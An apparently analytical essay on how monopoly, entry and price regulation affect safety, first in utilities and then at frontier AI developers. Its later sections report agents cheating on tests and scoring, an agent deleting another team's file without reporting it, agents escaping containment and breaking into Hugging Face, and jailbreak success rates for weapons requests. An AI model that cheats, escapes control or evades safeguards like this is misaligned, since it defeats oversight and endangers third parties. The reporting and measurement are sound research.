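In these examples the entrant is as capable as the dominant developer, or a few months behind. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) argue in *Safety vs. Performance* that an entrant with much less data could produce a better-performing model by neglecting safety. A large company can't do this as easily, because regulators demand more of companies that use a lot of computing power. Its many users are also more likely to discover its model's faults, so unsafe output does more damage to its reputation.

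In their model, each company receives training examples and decides what share to label with the most useful answer and what share with the safest one. Users choose the model that performs best. Each company maximises performance, subject to a limit on how unsafe its model can be before its reputation suffers, and the limit is stricter for the incumbent. Safety labels pull the incumbent's model away from the most useful answers, and more data can't correct this. If the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit, the amount of data the entrant needs is proportional to

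(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν),

where L measures how far the safest answers differ from the most useful ones, τ is how much unsafe behaviour the incumbent can get away with, and ν is how quickly errors fall as data increase. For language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν to be about 0.34.

If stricter scrutiny raises the share of examples the incumbent must label for safety from 10% to 20%, the performance it gives up quadruples, because the loss grows with the square of the share. The entrant then needs only about a sixtieth as much data as before. If the most useful answer were always the safest, the incumbent would give up nothing and the entrant would have no such advantage.

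When the incumbent's data are limited, the amount of data the entrant needs at first grows in proportion to the incumbent's. As the incumbent's data grow further, doubling them raises the amount the entrant needs by only about 68%, and eventually that amount stops growing. An entrant that also has a safety limit can still succeed with a finite amount of data if its limit is looser than the incumbent's. But halving the performance advantage it gets from the looser limit multiplies the data it needs by about 8, or about 15 once that advantage is small.

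Jagadeesan and colleagues see a dilemma for regulators. Scrutinising dominant companies makes entry easier, but the entrants succeed by being less safe, which leads to "a race to the bottom for safety." Holding entrants to the same standard would prevent this but also remove the advantage that helps them enter. The race is inferred rather than shown by the model, which fixes each company's safety limit in advance, so the incumbent never becomes less careful in response to the threat of entry. The model also leaves out what happens after entry. An entrant that attracted millions of users would presumably come under the same scrutiny as the company it had overtaken.

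### Somewhere else to go

A credible entrant also gives worried customers and employees somewhere else to go. This option is more useful to employees, because they see test results that the company doesn't publish and may know about a danger long before it hurts anyone.

Suppose a developer could save $200 million a year by cancelling a testing programme that its researchers think essential, but replacing each researcher who left over the decision would cost $5 million. If a rival or a well-funded start-up would hire them, 100 might leave, and the developer would keep the programme to avoid losing $500 million. If the researchers had nowhere comparable to work, only ten might leave, and the developer would cancel the programme because replacing them would cost $50 million. This is perhaps the best argument that entry can discourage hidden risks, since it doesn't depend on customers noticing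 them.

The threat of entry has partly materialized at least once. Korinek and Vipra write that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. Anthropic gave other worried researchers an alternative employer. It also added a developer to the race, and five years later it was selling more than OpenAI.

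## How does price regulation of a monopoly affect safety?

If neither rivals nor potential entrants hold down a monopolist's price, a government can do so by law. Most governments regulate the prices of electricity networks, which are natural monopolies. *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (Brown and Sappington, 2023) compares the main methods. A price cap sets a maximum price, often for four or five years, and the firm keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs during that time. Rate-of-return regulation lets the firm recover its costs plus a set return on the money it has invested in equipment and buildings.

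### A ceiling on price

Take the earlier monopolist that chooses how many dollars of care, x, to put into each unit. A unit costs 10 + x dollars to make and does 16/x dollars of expected harm to its buyer. Without regulation, the firm charges $20 and chooses x = 4, because buyers will pay a dollar more for every dollar of harm it prevents. Under a cap it can't collect that dollar. Extra care now pays only by attracting more buyers, so with a ceiling of p dollars the firm maximises

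(p − 10 − x)(30 − p − 16/x),

and chooses x = 4√((p − 10)/(30 − p)). The last column of the table adds the 20/x dollars of harm per unit that the product did to strangers in the earlier example.

| | Care per unit | Harm to buyer per unit | Units sold | Total harm to strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monopolist, no cap, price $20 | $4.00 | $4.00 | 6.0m | $30m |
| Monopolist, cap of $16 | $2.62 | $6.11 | 7.9m | $60m |
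| Monopolist, cap of $14 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 8.0m | $80m |
| Competitive firms, price $14 | $4.00 | $4.00 | 12.0m | $60m |

A price cap of $14 matches the competitive price but produces only half the competitive level of care, because a careless monopolist loses only some of its customers, while a careless competitive firm would lose them all. Buyers still gain from the cap, since price and harm together come to $22, compared with $24 without a cap. Nearly all of that gain comes from the first cut, to $16. Lowering the cap from $16 to $14 saves buyers $2 in price but costs them $1.89 in extra harm, and at $12 they would be no better off than with no cap. Strangers do worst under the tight cap, because the firm sells more units and takes less care with each.

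The regulator can fix this if it can measure harm. Suppose it keeps the $14 cap and sets a standard of $4 of harm per unit. It fines the firm a dollar for each dollar of harm above the standard and pays it a dollar for each dollar below. The firm then chooses x = 4, sells 12 million units and breaks even. To protect strangers as well, the regulator would have to include harm to them in the fine and raise the cap to $16 to pay for the extra care. The firm would then choose x = 6, which is the best level for everyone combined.

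Firms have found many ways to comply with a price ceiling by selling something worse. Mulligan and Tsui (2016), in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, report that American manufacturers put less candy in each bar under government price controls during the Second World War. Japanese doctors, who faced a ceiling on the price of a visit, sometimes split an injection in two so that the patient had to come back. Both examples come from markets with many sellers, so the problem isn't limited to monopolies.

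A longer price cap also gives a firm more to gain from cutting safety spending, because the firm keeps the savings until the regulator resets the price. If it cuts $100 million a year at the start of a five-year cap, it keeps $500 million, compared with $100 million if it makes the same cut in the last year. Some regulators reduce this incentive by making firms share unusually high profits with customers. A firm that had to hand back half would keep only $250 million from the early cut. It would also keep only half of any savings from greater efficiency, which is why Brown and Sappington expect less cost-cutting under such schemes.

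### A return on capital

Now suppose the regulator lets the same firm recover its costs plus 10% a year on its capital, although investors would have accepted 8%. The firm can protect buyers equally well by buying $20 million of automatic monitoring equipment that lasts ten years or by paying inspectors $2.5 million a year. In the first year, the equipment would cost customers $4 million, made up of $2 million in depreciation and $2 million in return to the firm. The inspectors would cost less, but the firm buys the equipment because it earns no return on wages, while the equipment earns investors $400,000 more that year than they would have accepted.

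Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962. It usually counts as a defect of rate-of-return regulation, because it makes firms use too much capital. But a monopolist may also supply too little quality, and if quality takes capital, the extra capital can offset the shortfall in quality. This helps explain why Spence thought this kind of regulation might suit markets where quality varies.

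The offset fails when safety depends on people's time. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* gives the example of tree trimming, which keeps branches off power lines but earns an electricity company no return. A company might earn more by cutting such work. *Retooling Ratemaking* (Mapes, Springett and Little, 2021) explains that American regulators have often set a utility's price from an estimate of its yearly costs, without checking afterwards that it spent the money as planned. If the regulator allows such a company $2.5 million for inspectors and it spends $1.5 million between reviews, it keeps the other $1 million, as it would under a price cap.

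Two small water companies owned by American Water Works show how this happens. The Tennessee company's prices covered the cost of 109 employees, but its staff fell from 107 in 2009 to 87 by the time of its 2011 price review, when it asked for enough money to employ 110. Its president admitted that maintenance was behind schedule. The company had not considered reducing the dividend it paid to its parent. In West Virginia, the company testified that it needed 316 employees, got the money for them, and a few weeks later announced that it would lay off 31. The state's regulator blocked the layoffs that it thought would affect safety and reliability, and said it didn't have to wait for service to fail first. (Mapes represented the workers' union in both cases, so she is not a neutral witness, though the staffing figures come from official hearings.)

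The best-known case is Pacific Gas and Electric, which supplies much of northern California. In 2010, one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and destroying 35 homes. According to a press account that Mapes and colleagues cite, the company had collected $224 million more than its authorised revenue over the previous decade while spending millions less than it should have on maintenance. The state's regulator fined it $1.6 billion, then a record for an American utility. In 2018, a worn hook broke on a company power line that was almost a century old, starting the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

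The company's record shows how long neglect can last before anyone outside the company notices, and it suggests that even a very large fine may not prevent the next disaster. But one company's record can't show that regulation caused the neglect, because an unregulated monopolist might have neglected the line too.

### Power cuts and telephone faults

Regulators have replaced rate-of-return rules with price caps in many industries since the 1980s, starting with telephones, so the two can be compared. *Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives*, a blog post on the theory of regulation, recounts that British Telecom's service began to deteriorate shortly after the government privatised the company in 1984 and capped its prices. David Sappington's 2003 review of the American evidence found that some aspects of telephone service improved under price caps and similar schemes while others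 got worse.

For electricity, the effect of price regulation seems to depend on whether the regulator also penalises bad service. Brown and Sappington report a study by Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka of American utilities between 1993 and 1999. Power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation (price caps and similar schemes), except where the scheme included explicit fines for poor service.

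The effect of the fines is less certain. In *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, Malla compared 62 American utilities between 1998 and 2011. Customers lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year where utilities faced quality standards backed by fines or rewards, and for 144 minutes elsewhere. But the utilities differed in other ways, such as how many of their lines ran underground. After adjusting for these differences, Malla estimated that the standards shortened power cuts by slightly less than 4%, and found no clear effect on how often they happened. Utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, the kind of spending that a price cap discourages.

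Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, found much larger effects at 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the time customers spent without power fell by an average of 40%, and the number of interruptions by 45%. Networks with poor service have more room to improve, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

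Price caps don't always make service worse. *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow, 2014) reports that power cuts in Britain became rarer and shorter after the government privatised the electricity industry in 1990 and capped its prices. Joskow warns that privatisation, restructuring and new price rules often arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. In Ontario, by contrast, reliability declined after ten years of incentive regulation, according to *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2009).

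Even an experienced regulator has trouble deciding how large the penalties should be. In its 2004 review, Britain's regulator put about 4% of a distributor's revenue at risk for poor service. Joskow writes that "nobody really knows" whether that was the right amount. The fines for failures on the national transmission network implied that a megawatt-hour of lost electricity was worth £33,000, roughly ten times the value implied by the rules for local networks. The regulator chose the higher figure to get managers' attention and hadn't tried to calculate it from customers' losses.

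### Nuclear plants that lost their guaranteed prices

Nuclear safety is closer than power cuts to what worries people about AI, because the accidents that matter most are extremely rare, rather than common and easy to count. When American states opened their electricity markets around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

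*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares changes in safety at reactors that were sold and freed from price regulation with changes at reactors that stayed under it. Safety did not get worse after the sales and, if anything, improved. Malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fires and serious enforcement actions all became less frequent, and workers received less radiation. Hausman notes that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Safety held up even though the reactors ran more and produced more electricity after the sales.

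She thinks the new owners had a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day more than it costs to run, and a $2 million repair would reduce the chance of a 30-day shutdown by ten percentage points. An owner that sells at market prices would save $3 million on average by making the repair, which is more than the repair costs. An owner whose regulated price covers its costs whatever happens may lose little from a shutdown and so may skip the repair.

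It is less certain that deregulation improved safety than that it did no harm. In a replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only earlier years. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Neither side's data can directly measure the risk of a meltdown.

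Hausman also stresses that her explanation requires a strict safety regulator with the power to close a dangerous plant. Without one, an unsafe reactor would keep earning $1 million a day until something broke. She adds that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs, since it has few future profits to protect. The lesson for AI is that high margins from market prices can support safety when a regulator can halt the operations that earn them.

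### Rivals who can't compete on price

A government can also fix prices in a market with several sellers, who then have to compete for customers in other ways, which may include safety. Suppose two AI developers must both charge $5 a month, and each customer costs $2 a month to serve. If a $100 million safety improvement would win 50 million customer-months from the rival, the developer would earn $150 million from them after the cost of service, so it makes the improvement. At a fixed price of $3, it would earn only $50 million from the same customers and wouldn't make the improvement. Competition at a fixed price therefore encourages quality only if the profit margin is high enough to make customers worth winning.

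Hospitals provide the best-known evidence. In 2006 England began to let patients choose among hospitals for planned treatment, at prices set by the government. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) found that the reform saved lives where patients had more hospitals to choose from, without raising costs. But Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town (2003) found that hospitals in southern California that faced more competition for Medicare patients had higher death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, also sets the prices it pays, and it may have paid too little for hospitals to want more of these patients.

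In both cases the patient is the customer. New York's emissions tests also had a fixed price, and rival stations attracted drivers by passing cars that should have failed. If a regulator fixed the price of AI models and left several developers in the market, they might compete by making fewer mistakes for their users, but also by refusing fewer dangerous requests.

### A regulated AI developer

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed regulating AI with tools from utility law, such as a duty to serve customers on equal terms and limits on owning businesses at several levels of the industry. A government facing a single dominant developer could go further and regulate its price.

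The first case is a cap of $5 a month, the break-even price, on the AI monopolist in the earlier example. Dropping the safeguards that protect only strangers would save the company $500 million a year, or $2.5 billion over a five-year cap, and the cap removes the rent that conscientious owners could have used to pay for those safeguards. The cap could also distort the product in ways a regulator didn't foresee. If it applied to each token, the developer could have its models write longer answers, much as the Japanese doctors arranged extra visits.

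A cost-plus allowance would remove the developer's reason to cut safety spending. If the regulator let the developer recover its spending on safety research plus 10%, a $1 billion programme would earn it $100 million in profit. But the regulator would find it difficult to decide which spending counts as safety research. Making a model follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales, so the developer could relabel $400 million of product research as safety and collect $440 million from customers. If the return applied only to capital, the developer would prefer buying chips to hiring researchers. That could be worse than ordinary waste, because the developer could later use the chips to train more powerful models.

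Cost-plus still has some merit when nobody can specify quality in advance. *Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives* points out that the US Department of Defense has used cost-plus contracts for this reason. A firm that recovers its costs loses little by doing careful work. Brown and Sappington likewise conclude that cost recovery works well if a company already shares the regulator's aims and works hard at them, though they think this seldom happens. Cost-plus might be the best of the three policies for a developer whose managers sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but if they don't, it would mostly pay for larger budgets.

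The third policy is a quality standard with fines. It could work well for frequent failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, if the regulator tested the models itself or could rely on incident reports. It would do much less about catastrophes. A developer with a 0.1% chance of causing one each year has a 99% chance of going a decade without one. If the developer doubles the risk, that chance falls only to 98%. Either way, the regulator would almost certainly see no catastrophe and have nothing to fine.

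A fine after the event also could not match the harm, because the developer would be unable to pay a fine that large. Brown and Sappington note that electricity regulators face the same limit. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, sought bankruptcy protection in January 2019, two months after the Camp Fire.

All three policies fail when safety can't be measured. The cap rewards safety cuts that nobody can see, the allowance pays for work that nobody can judge, and the standard has no failures to count. Laffont and Maskin (1987), in *Monopoly with Asymmetric Information about Quality*, prove that when a regulator can't observe the quality of a monopolist's product, under some conditions it does best to require the same sales whether the product is good or bad. Quality is fixed in their model, but a firm that could choose it would have little reason to pay for improvements under such a rule.

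Electricity regulators partly address this problem by regulating precautions instead of results. They often order a network to make specific investments against rare disasters, such as burying cables, and let it recover the cost. West Virginia's regulator did something similar when it blocked the layoffs. An AI regulator could require a minimum number of testing staff, or a minimum share of computing power for safety research, and send auditors to check. A developer could still meet these requirements with useless work, so the auditors would need to understand the work they were checking.

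Monopoly would make regulators' job harder in two ways. Regulators of local networks can compare one company's costs and service with another's, which Brown and Sappington call yardstick regulation, but they could not do this with a sole AI developer. And a nuclear regulator can shut one reactor while others keep supplying power, but closing a sole developer would cut off everyone who depends on it.

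## What do frontier developers spend on safety, and does it follow market position?

No leading AI developer publishes its total spending on safety or the share of its computing power that safety work uses. Outsiders must rely on occasional disclosures, counts of research papers, surveys and tests of finished models, which all measure different things. A regulator that wanted to set a minimum level of safety spending would first need to know what developers spend now.

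### Computing power and money

The best-known figure comes from a promise that OpenAI didn't keep. In July 2023, it pledged that over the next four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after its two leaders left in May 2024. People familiar with the team told Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

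Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would soon have mattered less, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been little more than 1% of the 2025 capacity.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed another 20% figure, but for something much narrower. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves. If a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 to run monitored models, the monitoring takes another 6 units, or 6% of the total. This is a running cost, like the filters discussed earlier, and doesn't include research into safer ways of training models.

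Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research and development, but this split doesn't separate safety research from the rest. Outsiders can't easily estimate the safety share. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems.

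Dollar figures exist mainly for grants to outside researchers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists a $7.5 million grant from OpenAI to an alignment research fund and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI's grant equals about 80 minutes of its current sales. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, has promised at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, but that sum covers both health and what the foundation calls AI resilience, and the foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money.

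### Staff, papers and grades

For the same index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"), and those people work on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but didn't give their sizes. xAI didn't return the survey, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

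Published research is easier to count. The index counts papers on preventing large-scale harm from AI, but not capability research or papers on ordinary factual errors. Seven outside experts also graded each developer on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Developer | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2025 | Safety papers, January–May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
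| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | 1 | 3 |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | F | F | F | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 0 | 0 |

The three developers with the most capable models also have the best safety grades and publish the most safety research. Among the other developers, capability corresponds poorly to these measures. xAI, which some count among the frontier developers, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

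The ranking of the top developers also depends on how market position is measured. Anthropic has the highest sales, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic may be closing that gap, since its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

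Safety research doesn't seem to have grown with sales. Anthropic's eight papers in five months amount to about 19 a year, slightly fewer than in 2025, although the combined sales of Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled between January and August 2026. Paper counts can be misleading, because one paper may take a month and another two years, and a developer can do research without publishing it.

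Safety's share of a developer's published research can also differ from its share of the developer's actual work. For *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke had an AI model sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share rose over time at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate website for alignment research, and that developers seldom publish their work on making language models more capable. If a developer completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects and publishes 50 of each, safety makes up half of its published work but a tenth of its actual work.

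Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a developer can also raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. Still, every developer that got a passing grade for current harms got a lower one for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. That is roughly what theory predicts if customers reward protection from everyday harm and hardly anyone pays for protection against catastrophe. But the two grades may reflect different standards, and "current harms" includes some harm to people who aren't customers, such as harm from military use.

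### How long do developers test?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers only days to examine a new model, down from months, partly because of pressure to keep up with rivals. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked for the longest continuous access an outside tester had before a model's release. The survey records only two answers, both "more than two weeks"; the next option up was "more than three weeks".

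These answers don't show whether developers shorten testing when a rival launches a model. Finding out would require the start and end dates of testing for a series of releases, along with the rivals' launch dates. The date when staff begin using a model also matters, because they may use it while testers are still examining it. OpenAI told the institute that outside tests of its model had finished only after broad use inside the company.

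### One company with very different models

Tests of finished models avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a developer says about itself. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times.

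The table's rates come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reported results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
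| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone cover almost nine-tenths of the range. Google ranks third among these four developers if judged by Neon and last if judged by Flash. Its profits, owners and rivals are the same for all three models, so its market position can't explain why one cheats nearly eight times as often as another. Flash is from an older generation and a cheaper line, which may explain part of the gap. But Neon and Hydrogen are both Gemini 4 models, and Hydrogen still cheats more than twice as often as Neon.

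Cheating mostly hurts the user, but some tests in the tracker cover harm to other people. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons gets past Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. For biological weapons, the single-attempt rates are 2.9% and 6.2%. Astra is ten times better than Neon at avoiding cheating but only about twice as good at blocking biological misuse. This is consistent with developers competing hardest on faults that customers notice, but two models are far too few to establish it.

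Rankings of developers can also change quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported that three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11% to 14% of cybersecurity tests and two Anthropic models in 8% to 9%. In Gray Swan's test five months later, OpenAI's newest models did better than Anthropic's. The tests and models were different, so OpenAI may not have overtaken Anthropic on any single measure. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on the specific methods used to train a model, not only on how capable it is.

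### Why might market leaders be safer?

Even a perfect correlation between leadership and safety wouldn't show that rents pay for safety. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it had no current rent to spend. It might still be careful in order to protect future profits, but there are at least three other explanations.

A developer with more capable models may do more safety work whatever its profits, because a model that can break into computers, for example, gives it more to guard against. Its researchers can also use better models to help with that work.

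Another is culture. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its commercial direction, years before Anthropic had large sales. If their concern for safety also attracted talented researchers, it could have produced both the safety work and the market leadership.

Regulation could produce the same pattern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. If a law made every developer of models above a certain size spend $500 million on testing, the leading developers would spend more on testing than their followers even if none of them earned any rent, because only the leaders build such models. But Mistral, which is based in the European Union, has the lowest score in the index, so regulation isn't the whole explanation.

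The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged in 2025 that direct studies were lacking, and grades for nine developers don't fill that gap. Changes within one company are better evidence, because a company's culture and legal position usually change more slowly than the competition it faces.

Even these changes are hard to interpret. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth in the index and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework in the meantime, but no obvious change in either company's market power explains their moves in the ranking.

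### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers describe how competition affects them more directly in their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release models with certain dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI "may adjust its requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

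A clause like this gives the least careful developer influence over the others. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance in any year of releasing such a system. The chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and 57% with eight. A merger would therefore make the clause less likely to apply, unless the developer it removed would never have triggered the clause.

Anthropic's commitment to delay now depends on how close its rivals are. In its first policy, in 2023, it promised to pause whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. In the 2026 version, it promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do, so strong precautions by one of them could be counterproductive.

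Neither condition could release a sole developer from its promises, because it would have no rivals to be careless or catch up. The clauses are some of the clearest evidence that developers expect competition to limit their caution. A company could also use them to avoid an expensive delay and blame its rivals for that choice.

Two other developers weakened their promises, though the wording that the index quotes doesn't mention rivals. Google DeepMind first said that it "would" put development on hold, then that it might, and later removed any mention of doing so. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at its highest danger level with "Develop with Mitigations". xAI, which failed the index, still promises to shut down a dangerous system fully until it has a more targeted response. A company can easily make a strong promise if nobody inside it has the authority to enforce it, and the index's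 reviewers found no such authority at xAI.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. Closer competition and more capable models are both plausible causes. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability cost developers almost nothing in 2023, when models were far from that level, but could now cost them billions.

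Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that these include agreement by several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, on terms that outsiders can verify. Such conditional support is how developers would behave in the race models.

### OpenAI's two pauses

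OpenAI nevertheless slowed down twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In July, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It then paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

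Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the company's new rules, which give staff 30 minutes after an alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run or test.

The second pause also followed an escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

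These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument about competition, which is that it makes delay impossible. OpenAI had close rivals and still accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". But each pause came after something had gone wrong at OpenAI, and a third escape could have brought lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. The company therefore had selfish reasons to stop, which makes the pauses weaker evidence that it would delay to prevent a harm that hadn't yet embarrassed it.

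They also didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI decided on August 7 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and customers were using it by September 11. Siddiqui (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A shortage like this makes monitoring more expensive, because the same chips could be serving paying customers. It may also make a pause in training cheaper, if the company can use the idle chips to serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

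Anthropic didn't join the August pause. It said its safeguards already prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that is true, the length of a pause is a poor measure of safety investment. By that measure, a developer that spent nothing on prevention and paused for two weeks after an escape would look more careful than one that spent $2 billion and had no escapes. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation.

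On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI described a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as an aspiration. Such a requirement would make safety effort visible before an accident instead of after one.

### The accord and the fall in AI shares

The White House accord may do little to slow the race, but it calls for internal teams and outside auditors, which could change how much safety work some of its six signatories do. xAI would have a real safety team for the first time, and Google DeepMind would get the formal audit that the index's reviewers said it lacked.

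If the companies keep to the accord, it will also make the effect of market position on safety harder to study. The six companies' safety efforts will become more alike whatever their profits, so comparing them with one another will understate any effect of market power. Comparing them with developers outside the accord, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, could overstate the effect, because the leading American developers all signed.

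The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is a better test. If expected profits fund safety work, developers that depend on outside investors should have cut it more than Google, which can draw on its advertising business. Outsiders would need quarterly figures for safety spending or staff to check this, but the three leading developers didn't give the Future of Life Institute even a single headcount. OpenAI's November account of its safeguards describes its policies but doesn't include a safety budget.

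Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, which might provide a partial answer. A researcher could use it to see whether safety vacancies fell faster than others as share prices dropped, but the comparison would also need a similar archive for Google.
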